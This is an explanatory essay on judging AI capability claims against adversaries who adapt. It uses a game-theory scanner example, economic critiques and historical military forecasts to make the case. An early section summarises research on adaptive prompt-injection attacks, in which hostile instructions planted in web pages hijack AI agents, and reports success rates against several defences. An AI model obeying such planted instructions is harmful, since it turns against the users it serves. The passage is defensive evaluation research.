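# Evaluating AI capability claims when opponents, users and competitors adapt

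## Why a test against a fixed opponent can mislead

A capability claim about an artificial intelligence (AI) system states what the system can do, such as find faults in software, pick out fraudulent tax returns or steer a drone. Some claims go further and say the system will give its owner a decisive advantage, one large and lasting enough to settle a contest despite the responses available to the other side. The evidence for this stronger claim often comes from a test in which only one party does anything new. In a test of fraud detection, for example, the fraudsters filed their returns before the system existed, so they could not have tried to evade it. Once the tax office starts using the system, fraudsters will hear of it and some will file differently. An evaluator has to ask how much of the measured performance will remain after they adapt. The evaluator can err by ignoring the response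 or by assuming one that comes late, costs too much or never comes, and past forecasters of decisive weapons made both mistakes.

In a static test, the opponent, user or environment does not change in response to the system tested. An adaptive opponent observes or learns about the system and changes behaviour to reduce its effect. Computer security researchers rely on this distinction, and their results indicate how large the gap can be. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) examines a privacy leak in which outsiders can sometimes infer what data was used to make a language model's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into pieces. The researchers scored attackers on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Against a defence that removes telltale tokens, a naive attacker scored 0.548, while an attacker who knew of the defence and adjusted to it scored 0.694. Another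 defence, which prunes rare tokens, lowered the adaptive attacker's score to about 0.591, but it required removing roughly 115,000 tokens.

The gap is wider for AI agents that read web pages and documents containing planted hostile instructions. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares several defences on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. On average, the best static attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the difference was 11.5 percentage points. Some defences with the best static scores let through up to half of the adaptive attacks, so the static test was a poor guide even for choosing between defences.

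Both studies tested a defence, and the fixed attacker made it look stronger than it was. When an attacking system is tested against a fixed defender, the error will tend to favour the attack. Some defences do hold up against attackers that adapt. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a defence against attackers who probe a model through the scores it returns. The paper reports that the defence kept its performance and beat two older methods under two adaptive attacks, counting the more successful attack in each case. Two attacks are a small sample of what a determined outsider might try, but a buyer would have learned much less from static tests alone.

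### Who responds

Opponents are the obvious responders. They want the system to fail, and they will pay something to bring that about.

Users and the people a system judges usually change their habits to get something they want, such as a job, a loan or an earlier finish to their work, rather than to defeat the system. Applicants rewrite their CVs to suit a screening program. Clerks who once checked every figure either stop checking or learn where the program is weak and check there. These changes can help or harm the system's owner, even if nobody intended them to.

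When competitors copy the system, buy something similar or build something better, the owner's lead shrinks even though the system still works as well as it did when it was tested.

The groups overlap. For example, a drink-driver who avoids a police checkpoint is both a person being judged and an opponent. Distinguishing the groups is still useful because a test that lets opponents adapt can entirely miss a change in users' habits, and neither that test nor one with a fixed opponent will show how soon a rival catches up.

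### The scanner and the smugglers

Suppose smugglers send 80% of their contraband into a country by route A and 20% by route B. The customs service has one scanner, which catches 90% of the contraband on the route where it is placed and nothing on the other. In a static test, customs places the scanner on route A and catches 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of all contraband. The smugglers then notice and move everything to route B, and the catch falls to zero.

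Moving to B is the smugglers' best response, meaning the action that serves a party best given what the other side is doing. If everyone has gone to B, customs' best response is to move the scanner there, and the smugglers should then go back to A. Since no fixed placement is safe, customs could place the scanner at random. Let *p* be the share of days on which the scanner is on A. Customs catches 0.9*p* of the goods sent by A and 0.9(1 − *p*) of those sent by B, and smugglers who know *p* will choose the route with the lower share. Customs does best by making the two shares equal, at *p* = ½. It then catches 45% of the goods whatever the smugglers do.

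| Share of contraband caught | Smugglers stay at 80/20 | All move to B | Smugglers split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner always on A | 72% | 0% | 45% |
| Scanner always on B | 18% | 90% | 45% |
| Scanner on A or B at random, half the time each | 45% | 45% | 45% |

The smugglers can run the same calculation. If they split their loads evenly, customs catches 45% wherever it puts the scanner, and any other split gives customs a placement that catches more. So customs can guarantee itself at least 45%, and the smugglers can hold it to 45%. Game theorists call this number the value of the game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite contest between two parties with directly opposed interests has one, provided that both may randomise. A strategy's exploitability is how far its result against a best response falls below the value. For a scanner fixed on A, it is 45 percentage points.

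The 45% figure assumes that smugglers commit to a route before they learn where the scanner is that day. If a lookout can phone ahead, they avoid the scanner every time and the catch is zero again. If an informer reveals their route and the scanner can still be moved, customs catches 90%.

The better choice also depends on the time horizon. Suppose smugglers learn slowly, and the share on A drops by ten points a month, from 80% to 70% to 60% and so on. The fixed scanner then catches 72%, 63% and 54% in the first three months, which is better than 45%. Its catch rate falls to 45% in the fourth month and below that in the fifth. A customs service that wanted results for only one season would be right to leave the scanner on A.

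A field trial with police in Rajasthan, India, had nearly this structure. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) describes a randomised campaign against drunk driving in which some police stations kept their sobriety checkpoint at the best location and others rotated it among three. The trial covered 183 police stations in 11 districts, according to *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials. Where police moved the checkpoint around, accidents at night fell by 17% and deaths at night by 25%. Checkpoints that stayed in one place made no significant difference. The researchers also found direct signs that drivers learned where the police stood and planned around it. In the trial's public registry entry, Banerjee and his co-authors (2017) estimate that the best policy would put half of all checks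 on roads that had less drunk driving to begin with. That split resembles the half-and-half scanner, but it depends on those drivers' habits and may not hold elsewhere.

A count of night accidents alone may overstate the trial's gain, because some of the danger may have moved to other hours. *Neighborhood*, a set of research summaries from the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy (CEBCP), notes signs that daytime accidents rose where checkpoints rotated.

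In Chile, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (*Slippery Fish*, 2022) audited vendors who sold fish illegally and sent mystery shoppers to check on them every day. Audits on a predictable schedule worked less well, as the scanner example would suggest. Very frequent audits also worked less well, which the example would not suggest, because each visit taught the vendors something about the loopholes. In Rajasthan, CEBCP reports that two or three rotating checkpoints a week worked better than one. Whether more frequent checks help evidently depends on how much the people being checked learn from each one.

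### Two older forms of the problem

Economists ran into this difficulty in the 1970s, when governments judged policies by simulating them in large statistical models fitted to past data. Lucas objected in his 1976 essay *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that the equations in such a model summarise decisions people made under the old policy. A new policy changes what households and firms expect, which changes how they act and therefore the equations that describe their behaviour. In his words, "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

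The best-known case is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of employment and output to be high when prices rise fast. The models of the day implied that a government could buy permanently high employment with permanently higher inflation. Lucas imagined sellers who see the price of their own goods at once but have to guess at the general price level. When a seller's price goes up, he cannot tell whether customers want more of his goods or whether everything has become dearer, so he produces somewhat more. In the simplest version of the model this gives

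output = trend + *b* × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

If *b* is, say, 0.5 and sellers expect 2% inflation but get 4%, output rises 1% above trend. As long as average inflation stays near 2%, an economist studying the record will find a dependable link between inflation and output. But if the government then aims for 4% every year, sellers come to expect 4%, the bracketed term falls to zero, and output returns to trend while inflation stays at 4%.

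Lucas granted that the models forecast well over a few quarters, but he argued that this success did not support their simulations of a policy nobody had yet tried. The same caution applies to a test score earned before anyone had reason to respond to it. Lucas thought prediction was still possible if the new policy follows a rule that people understand, because an analyst can work out what they will want to do under it and base an estimate on that. He thought the response to a series of arbitrary, unannounced moves could not be forecast.

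Goodhart's law came out of the troubled record of a system of monetary control that the British authorities adopted in 1971. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of a 1975 paper, examines that record, and *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997) recounts what happened. In 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist advising the Bank of England, and his colleagues had found a fairly stable relation between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for dropping direct limits on bank credit, since interest rates alone should then be enough to control the amount of money. Without the limits, banks competed for deposits by offering much better rates. Broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, rose sharply in 1972 and 1973, and Goodhart's equation for it broke down within a couple of years of publication.

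Goodhart's joking summary was that when a government relies on such a regularity for control, "that regularity will collapse". A later paraphrase gave the familiar wording that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Goodhart notes that critics blamed loose monetary policy for the episode. But he also points out that the equation for narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main gauge, kept working through 1973, and that in most developed countries the preferred measure failed worst. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a discussion paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, cites 1985 work by Andersen that shows a similar pattern across countries. The comparison between targeted and untargeted measures is better evidence than the British breakdown alone, which could have had several causes.

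### Why the response may not hurt

Adaptation can increase an effect as well as erase it, as an example in Lucas's own essay shows. Two other economists, Hall and Jorgenson, had estimated how much a tax credit for investment would raise firms' spending on equipment, assuming that firms took the credit to be permanent. Lucas asked what would happen if firms knew that it came and went. They would hurry to invest while it lasted. For a credit that stays on for a year and off for five on average, he calculated an effect about 4.5 times the original estimate, and for the extreme case of a credit that is frequent but always brief, about 7 times. He thought that realistic delays would reduce these ratios somewhat. Even so, a forecast that left out the firms' response would have been far too low, because the response was what the government wanted.

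Users of a new tool can be in the same position as those firms. New users give a program the wrong tasks and trust it in the wrong places, so a test in their first week measures their inexperience along with the program. Practice may raise the result, or lower it by making them careless, so the direction of the change has to be measured.

The owner adapts too. The zero in the scanner example depends on the assumption that customs does nothing as its catch disappears, which is as odd as assuming that smugglers never change route. The Bank of England adapted at the end of 1973 by penalising banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. According to Goodhart, broad money growth then slowed rapidly, at least at first.

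Some opponents cannot respond, or cannot respond in time. Suppose that a fifth of the contraband is too heavy for the roads on route B. Customs then catches 18% with the scanner fixed on A, even after all the other smugglers have left that route. If more than half of the contraband has to stay on A, the fixed placement permanently beats the random one. Against a slow opponent, a fixed placement can have a temporary advantage. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024), in a later version of the checkpoint paper, argue that police can concentrate on the most productive spot while offenders are still learning. How long that learning takes is an empirical question. Lucas expected most adaptation to be slow, but he thought that people would react at once to a tax surcharge that the government had announced as temporary. A system that works on nature may have no opponent at all. Proteins do not change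 shape in response to the program that predicts their structure, so a static test is the right one for that program.

### Capability and advantage

A capability is what a system does under test conditions, while an advantage is what its owner gains over someone else. The scanner's capability is the same in every cell of the table above, where it detects 90% of the contraband that passes it. But the share of all contraband that customs stops ranges from nothing to 90%, depending on where the scanner stands and what the smugglers know.

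Competitors can eliminate the advantage a capability gives without reducing the capability itself. Suppose two freight firms each spend £10 on handling a parcel, and one buys a planning system that cuts its cost to £7, giving it a £3 lead. A year later the other firm buys the same system. The first firm still handles parcels for £7, and its customers may well pay less than before, but its lead is gone. An evaluator who reports only the saving describes the capability correctly but doesn't show whether the firm has an advantage over its competitor.

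The ranking of two systems can even reverse if only the better one is tested against opponents who adapt. A cheap scanner that catches 60% of the contraband passing through it stops 48% of all contraband when it is on route A and smugglers never change their habits. The 90% scanner stops 45% when smugglers respond as well as they can.

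## What past forecasts of decisive technologies got right and wrong

The smugglers in the scanner example change route as soon as doing so benefits them. Real opponents have taken from a few weeks to several years to adapt to a new technology, and some never did. Forecasters have been wrong both about opponents who adapted and about those who didn't. Most of the cases here come from war, where officials wrote down what they expected and others later counted the losses.

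### The bomber

On 10 November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister then serving as Lord President of the Council, told the House of Commons that no power on earth could protect the man in the street from bombing. "The bomber will always get through," he said in the speech, reprinted as *The Air Threat* (1932). He reasoned that the defenders of any large town would have to search too much sky to count on meeting the attackers.

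This was a fair description of 1932, when nobody had a good way to detect approaching bombers. British scientists first showed in February 1935 that radio waves could detect an aircraft at a useful distance. A year later, when Baldwin was prime minister again, an MP asked whether he still held his earlier opinion. Hansard's *Air Defence* records his reply that "valuable progress has been made" and that he could not give details. By the summer of 1940, controllers were using reports from a chain of coastal radar stations to direct fighter squadrons. The German air force lost so many aircraft by day that in September it turned mainly to night raids. The response had taken about five and a half years from the first radar test and was still incomplete, because British fighters found few bombers in the dark that autumn.

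While the response was in preparation, politicians treated it as settled that the bomber would get through. In one later debate, according to Airminded's *It's that quote again — II* (2019), Baldwin took this as proof that Britain needed as many military aircraft as its rivals, while the Labour opposition took it to mean that more aircraft were useless.

British officials also had to estimate how much harm bombers would do once they arrived, and they used a simple multiplier. According to *The Expected Consequences*, a chapter in Richard Titmuss's official history of Britain's wartime social services, the Air Staff settled in 1924 on fifty casualties per ton of bombs, a figure it took from the German raids of 1917–18. The evidence was thin, since Hansard (1937) lists only 25 raids on the County of London, with 594 people killed and 1,708 injured. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil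 departments no longer knew where the fifty came from, but they kept using it. That year the Committee of Imperial Defence, which planned for war, assumed sixty days of bombing with 600,000 dead and 1.2 million injured. The department for air-raid precautions later raised the multiplier to 72, based on a report that 42 tons of bombs had caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona.

In a later chapter, *Arithmetic of Stress*, Titmuss compares these figures with the outcome. Enemy attacks killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the war and injured about 235,000. About 71,000 tons of bombs fell on the United Kingdom. At fifty casualties a ton, they would have caused 3.5 million casualties, twelve times the number recorded. That comparison somewhat overstates the Air Staff's error, because many bombs landed where few people lived. In night raids on large cities the rate was 15 to 20 casualties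 a ton, so the multipliers were between two and a half and five times too high.

Part of the difference came from responses that the multiplier left out. The government moved well over a million people out of the cities in the first days of September 1939, and casualty rates in London were much lower even a few miles from the centre. Shelters spread people out at night. But Titmuss also blames uncritical use of old evidence, a lack of research into the effects of high explosive, and an overestimate of German air strength. He does not divide the error among these causes, so we cannot attribute the whole tenfold gap in deaths to adaptation.

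The estimates also led planners to prepare for the wrong problem. The Ministry of Health issued a million burial forms in April 1939, and a committee of psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. Mass panic did not occur, but many more people lost their homes than their lives. Planners had given little thought to these survivors and had underestimated how much housing a ton of bombs would damage. Bombing drove 35 people out of their homes for every civilian killed.

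### Sonar and the night attack

The British navy was confident in asdic, its name for sonar, as a defence against submarines. Asdic sends out a pulse of sound and detects the echo from a submerged hull. In 1937 the Naval Staff advised a committee on the defence of shipping that submarines should never again come close to cutting off Britain's supplies, as they had in 1917.

The forecast assumed that submarines would attack from under water. Asdic was poor at detecting a boat on the surface, and at night a lookout could hardly see one either. Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's U-boats, had attacked on the surface at night himself in 1918, and he recommended the tactic, which needed no new equipment, in a book published in 1939. In October 1940, a little over a year into the war, U-boats attacking mainly in this way sank 20 of the 35 merchant ships in convoy SC 7 and 12 in convoy HX 79 within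 a few days.

Asdic still detected submerged boats, but fewer U-boats were attacking submerged. The British needed a countermeasure of their own, meaning a change in equipment, behaviour or rules intended to reduce a capability's effect. In the spring of 1941, escorts began to carry short-wave radar that could detect a surfaced submarine. They also learned to locate U-boats by their radio signals, and aircraft gradually closed the gaps in the convoys' air cover. In May 1943, after losing about forty boats in a month, Dönitz withdrew from the main North Atlantic convoy routes. That was roughly two and a half years after the attack on SC 7, and thousands of sailors had died in between. A forecaster who said in 1940 that the night attack would eventually fail would have been right, but the forecast would not have helped the people sailing in the convoys.

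### The atomic monopoly

After 1945 the United States faced a competitor, the Soviet Union, that was trying to build its own atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviets might need as long as twenty years. He relied heavily on the weakness of Soviet industry and on the Soviets being short of uranium, since the Americans and British had tried to buy up the world's high-grade ore.

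Soviet scientists tested their first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. This interval is the catch-up lag, the time a competitor takes to reach a level of capability after the leader does. Soviet agents inside the American project had passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. Soviet mines in Central Asia and eastern Europe supplied large quantities of lower-grade uranium ore, and Stalin gave the project priority for scarce labour and materials. The Americans had spent three years and about two billion dollars establishing that a bomb would work, so Soviet planners knew this from the start.

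Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who supervised American wartime science, made a good estimate. In September 1944 they warned that another country with good technical resources could catch up in three or four years. They had no better intelligence sources than Groves, but they assumed that other physicists could work out the American secrets. Their forecast did not become the accepted one. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, an American intelligence memorandum still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

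The length of the American atomic monopoly does not show how much it was worth. In June 1948, when only the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. American officials responded with an airlift and did not use or openly threaten to use atomic weapons. The bomb may have discouraged Stalin from going further, but there is no record of what he would otherwise have done.

### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

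In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk, and warned that AI was amplifying them. Many commentators feared that deepfakes, which are AI-made images, recordings or videos that imitate real people or events, would sway that year's elections.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases that a *WIRED* project had collected from elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice, for example, openly used a cloned one to read out his typed messages. For each of the other 39, they estimated that similar material would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. "Cheap fakes", made with actors or ordinary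 editing, were also more common than AI-made items, by seven to one in one American count and by more than twenty to one in Bangladesh.

The forecasts focused on the falling cost of making a fake, but Kapoor and Narayanan argue that this cost was never the main obstacle. A fake still has to reach people, and those who believe it mostly agree with its message already, so a crude fake works nearly as well as a sophisticated one. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that influencers, political consultants and other creators tend to make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone, which fact-checkers and journalists had not expected. They do so because hidden deception could bring legal trouble and damage their reputations.

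In the best-known deceptive case, voters in New Hampshire received calls in January 2024 in which a copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. A street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for one dollar, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. Within three weeks of the calls, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing limits on automated calls covered AI voices, and it later fined the consultant behind them $6 million. PolitiFact notes that the episode stood out partly because nobody repeated it. The fine may have deterred others, or they may have doubted that such a call would win votes.

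Other counts were also low. The Alan Turing Institute found 27 pieces of AI-made content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections of 2024. The German Marshall Fund's list, which started earlier and covered elections worldwide, has 133 entries.

These figures count known fakes and don't measure whether any votes changed. They would miss a convincing fake that nobody exposed, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their database may have gaps. The two had also predicted that the wave would not come, so they were judging their own forecast. Daniel Schiff, who researches political deepfakes, told PolitiFact that some had seemed quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility. The warnings may also have done some good, since Google and OpenAI restricted their chatbots' answers about the American election. The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that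 deepfakes flooded the 2024 elections, but it doesn't show that they had no effect, and it covers only one year's tools and habits.

### Iraq in 1991

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, American analysts began to estimate how many casualties the US would suffer in driving the Iraqi army out. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) collects their estimates. In September, a news magazine reported an official estimate of 20,000 to 30,000 Americans dead and wounded. Barry Posen, a political scientist, used casualty rates from Normandy in 1944 and the Arab–Israeli wars to estimate 4,000 to 10,000. Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution used a mathematical model of combat to estimate about 3,000 to 16,000. John Mearsheimer, another political scientist, compared the quality of the two armies without a model and predicted victory within a week with fewer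 than 1,000 American dead. According to *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, the US Third Army thought the war could last six months.

The ground war in the Gulf War lasted just over four days. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016) reports official American losses of 148 killed in action and 467 wounded. Trevor Dupuy, the institute's founder, had published a forecast, and the losses fell below the bottom of his range. Biddle's *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) puts the coalition's dead at 240 out of 795,000 troops. Biddle found that the best published forecast was too high by a factor of three, and some official projections reportedly by a factor of more than 200.

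Some of these numbers were not honest best guesses. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Was Ready for 20,000 Casualties* (1991) reports that General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition's forces, later described 20,000 as a worst case. His staff had used it to decide how many hospital beds to provide. Edward Luttwak, a strategist who had told the Senate to expect thousands of deaths, admitted to the Seattle Times, in *Prophets And Losses* (1991), that he had withheld his real forecast because he wanted to discourage a ground attack. The United States, which owned the technology, also adapted its plans. The early official figures probably assumed a frontal assault by a smaller force, and fear of such losses helped persuade the Bush administration to approve a larger force and a flanking attack. Still, Brookings' *Estimating Casualties in a War to Overthrow Saddam* notes that nearly all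 the independent analysts correctly expected a short, decisive war with far fewer American casualties than in Korea or Vietnam.

The usual explanation for the low losses was superior technology, but Stephen Biddle, a defence analyst, thought it incomplete. American tanks had thermal sights, which pick out warm objects through darkness and sand. But American units with the same tanks had fought hundreds of mock battles at the US Army's training centre in California against a practised opposing force simulating older Soviet tanks, and had almost always lost. Biddle concluded that the technology worked so well in Iraq because the Iraqis kept making mistakes that exposed them to it.

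Two of these mistakes would have been easy to correct. The Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles stood out on the flat desert and did not stop shells. The Guard's forward observers also gave no warning of the attack, although a one-word radio message would have been enough. The one adaptation the Iraqis had made only made things worse. After weeks of bombing, crews had learned to leave their tanks and take shelter when explosions began, so many tanks were empty when the ground attack arrived.

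Biddle drew on a detailed computer simulation of the battle fought on 26 February 1991 near a map line called 73 Easting. Analysts had built the simulation from battlefield surveys and interviews with participants, and could rerun it under different conditions. The table gives the losses of an American force of about 70 armoured vehicles.

| Conditions in the simulation | American vehicles lost |
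|---|---|
| As in the real battle | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly and receive a warning | Almost 50 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but receive no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis receive a warning but do not dig in | About 2 |
| Both Iraqi mistakes, but no American thermal sights or control of the air | 40 |
| Both Iraqi mistakes, but a strung-out American advance | More than 25 |

In these runs, correcting one mistake gained the Iraqis almost nothing. When they corrected both, the Americans lost more than 70% of their vehicles, and Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30. An evaluator who predicts that an opponent will adapt therefore needs to say how completely.

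The runs cover one battle in one model, and Biddle himself says that simulation is not reality. They cannot establish his larger claim that a competent Iraqi army would have inflicted losses on the scale of the pre-war forecasts. The political scientist John Mueller argued instead, in *The Perfect Enemy*, that the Iraqis had mostly lost the will to fight. That fits the conscripts at the border, who surrendered in large numbers. It fits the Guard less well, since at 73 Easting it counterattacked after nightfall and suffered some 600 casualties. On either account, the forecasters expected a defence that the Iraqi army did not mount, even though it had six months to prepare one.

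### Enigma

Germany's armed forces enciphered their radio messages on the Enigma machine, whose rotors scrambled each letter according to settings that changed regularly. German specialists believed that even an enemy with a captured machine would face too many possible settings to search in time. They did not account for the enemy building machines to do much of the searching, or exploiting careless operators and captured lists of settings. Polish mathematicians first broke Enigma in 1932. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park built on their work and were reading German air force messages in 1940 and much of the U-boat traffic from mid-1941.

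Dönitz noticed that convoys kept steering round his submarines, and he asked more than once whether the cipher was safe. The navy's investigators preferred other explanations, such as spies, radar and air patrols. The British encouraged these mistakes. They restricted the decoded messages to a small group, and before attacking a ship they had found through Enigma, they often sent an aircraft for the ship's crew to see.

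Germany had an effective countermeasure. On 1 February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats switched to an Enigma machine with a fourth rotor, and Bletchley Park could not read their traffic again until December. But the German navy had made the change as a general precaution and never concluded that the enemy was reading its messages. The army and air force kept the three-rotor machine as standard equipment, and Germany still relied on Enigma when it surrendered in 1945.

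Codebreaking gave the Allies one of their most useful sources of intelligence in the Second World War. An analyst in 1940 might reasonably have undervalued it by assuming that the Germans would notice a broken cipher and replace it. Opponents respond to what they notice, and the owner of a capability can sometimes keep it hidden. U-boats revealed the night surface attack the first time they used it, whereas codebreaking left the Germans with only unexplained setbacks.

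### Studies that score forecasts

Individual cases cannot show how often forecasters are right. Kott and Perconti tried to measure this in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018). They took five works from the 1990s and 2000 that described warfare around 2020, including a novel and a magazine article, and extracted 81 statements about specific technologies. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each statement from 0 (untrue) to 1 (entirely true).

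The forecasts Kott and Perconti assessed scored 0.76 on average. Those about sensing, communications, cyber warfare and command averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. An earlier study by Albright, which they cite, found a similar pattern in 1967 forecasts for the year 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communications were correct, against fewer than half in other fields. Fye and colleagues, however, found that only 14% of technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead succeeded. Much of that difference probably comes from the scoring, because Fye's team required an event to happen close to the predicted year, whereas Kott and Perconti asked only whether the technology existed by 2020.

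Kott and Perconti scored forecasts only on whether the technology existed. A statement scored 1, the full mark, if someone in any technologically developed country had tested a finished system, put it on sale or fielded it experimentally. They chose this standard because nobody can observe a weapon's effect until a war breaks out, and they set aside the same forecasters' predictions about how armies would fight. The standard makes sense for a research manager deciding what to fund. But it gives the same score whether one country has the technology or all of them do, so it doesn't measure advantage. One of the 81 statements predicted that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets. It was scored on whether such drones exist, not on how many reach a target when defenders jam and shoot at them, as both sides do in Ukraine. A 1932 forecast that fast long-range bombers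 would exist by 1940 would also have scored 1, even if its author had badly misjudged how many people they would kill.

The 0.76 may also overstate the forecasters' accuracy, because Kott and Perconti dropped statements too vague to judge and did not count important technologies that nobody had predicted. They call the second omission perhaps the most serious limitation of their study. But they also scored the forecasters strictly, removing every "if" and "possibly" and treating what remained as an unqualified prediction.

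The largest share of the statements came from a 2000 book by Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at Brookings. In 2018 he reviewed his own forecasts, grading the change in 29 kinds of military technology as moderate, high or revolutionary. His scale measures how fast the equipment improved, so his review also doesn't show how much the equipment helped its owner against an opponent who had time to respond.

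### What the cases can be used for

Nobody has scored a comparable sample of forecasts about whether a technology would be decisive, and the famous cases cannot substitute for one. Suppose experts make 100 such forecasts and 20 fail. Suppose also that writers retell half of the failures, because they make good stories, but only one in twenty of the successes. A reader would then come across 10 failures and 4 successes and conclude that 71% of forecasts fail, when the true figure is 20%.

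Secrecy distorts the record in the other direction. The British government kept its breaking of Enigma secret from the public until 1974, so a historian writing in 1970 about how quickly opponents adapt would have missed one of the best examples of an opponent who failed to. Forecasts can also bring about their own failure. Fear of the bomber encouraged Britain to pay for radar and plan the evacuation of civilians, and both then helped make the fear look exaggerated. Like any such collection, the cases in this section are a biased sample, because people chose them for being instructive.

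They are still useful as a list of responses that intelligent people overlooked, with some idea of how long each one took.

| Capability or threat | Response overlooked | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight bombing | Radar and directed fighters | About 5½ years from the first radar test |
| Bombing of cities | Evacuation and shelters | Days for the first evacuation, after years of planning |
| Asdic | Surface attack at night | About a year from the outbreak of war |
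| Night surface attack | Short-wave radar, radio location and air cover | About 2½ years |
| American atomic bomb | Espionage, poorer ore and a crash programme | Just over 4 years |
| Cloned voices in election calls | A ruling on automated calls | Under 3 weeks |
| Coalition technology in 1991 | None; forecasters assumed a competent defence | Not achieved in the 6 months available |
| Reading of U-boat messages | A fourth rotor | About 8 months, and the British overcame it in 10 more |

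The two quickest responses, the evacuation and the ruling on automated calls, used a plan or a law that already existed. Most responses that needed new equipment took years, although the fourth rotor took only about eight months. Eight hand-picked cases cannot prove a rule, but they are a reason to ask whether an opponent already has what it needs to respond. Response times also depend on the starting date used. The four years of the atomic monopoly are counted from the first American test, but Soviet agents had been reporting on the project since 1941, so the Soviet Union had about eight years' notice.

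## Writing the claim so that it can be tested

When Baldwin said that the bomber would always get through, he did not say for how long or against which future defences. In the autumn of 1940, his supporters could have cited the night raids, and his critics could have cited German losses by day. An evaluator can avoid such disputes by writing out the full claim before testing it.

### The six blanks

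A complete claim specifies all six variables in this sentence: *A* will gain over *B* on measure *M* by at least *X* for a period *T*, even if *B* responds with *R*.

The evaluator has to name the parties because a gain for one unit may mean little to its army. The measure has to be a rate, such as hits per drone launched or hits per thousand dollars. The amount of the gain needs a baseline, which is the result expected without the system, and a threshold fixed before anyone sees the results. The period needs a starting date. The claim also has to list the responses that the gain should survive.

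The period a claim covers can alone decide whether the claim is true, as the customs scanner from the first section shows. Suppose the claim is that a scanner fixed on route A will catch at least 50% of contraband every month, even if smugglers shift ten percentage points of their traffic to route B each month. The catch first drops below 50% in the fourth month, so the claim is true for a period of three months and false for four.

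The word "decisive" implies something about all six blanks but doesn't specify any of them. Suppose a new guidance system doubles the share of drones that hit their targets, and a supporter calls it decisive. If the front line does not move, he can say that he meant one sector, or that the effect will come next year. A sceptic can likewise name a countermeasure without saying when it will arrive. No result can prove either of them wrong until they agree on how to fill in the blanks.

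### Listing the responses

The last blank is the hardest to fill, so it helps to have a list of ways the other side can respond. It can evade the system, as the smugglers did, or harden whatever the system acts on, as a tank crew does by digging in. It can disrupt the system, such as by jamming its signals. It can copy the system, or substitute something different that gives the same result. It can deter the owner from using the system by threatening a penalty or retaliation. Or it can get the rules changed, as happened with cloned voices in election calls. Some responses fit two types, which is fine because the list is only a memory aid.

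For each response, the evaluator should record four things.

**Cost.** This includes what the responder gives up. A supply convoy that drives only at night may avoid some drones, but it delivers less.

An army needs time to notice a new weapon, prepare a countermeasure and spread it through its units. If these stages take two, four and six months, the countermeasure will be in partial use from the seventh month. A claim about the first year has to allow for this, but a claim about the first two months can ignore it.

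**What the responder must know.** Germany kept relying on Enigma because it did not know that the British could read it.

A response already in use deserves more weight than one that has worked only in a trial, and much more than one that has only been imagined. History can provide evidence that a response is feasible. RAND's *Breaching the Fortress Wall* (2007) drew on past terrorist conflicts to study how armed groups tried to overcome defensive technologies.

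Together these records make up most of a threat model, the stated assumptions about what an opponent wants, knows and can do. They also guard against excessive scepticism, because anyone who wants to dismiss an advantage on the grounds that "the enemy will adapt" has to say how and when the enemy will adapt, and what it would have to give up to do so.

### The marginal-risk framework

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed a similar six-step procedure for judging misuse of open foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models that people can download and modify. They wanted to estimate marginal risk, the risk such a model adds beyond what people can already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. They worked through the procedure for two kinds of misuse.

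| Step | Finding software faults automatically | Making fake intimate images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states | Individuals and online groups |
| Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already use automated tools | Photo editing and face-swapping already produce such images |
| Describe existing defences | Layered security, defenders' own searches, rewards for reporting faults | Removal by online platforms |
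| Give evidence of added risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding with open models | Widespread use and documented victims |
| Judge how easily new defences could be built | Fairly easily, since the same models help defenders | With difficulty, since nobody can recall a downloaded model |
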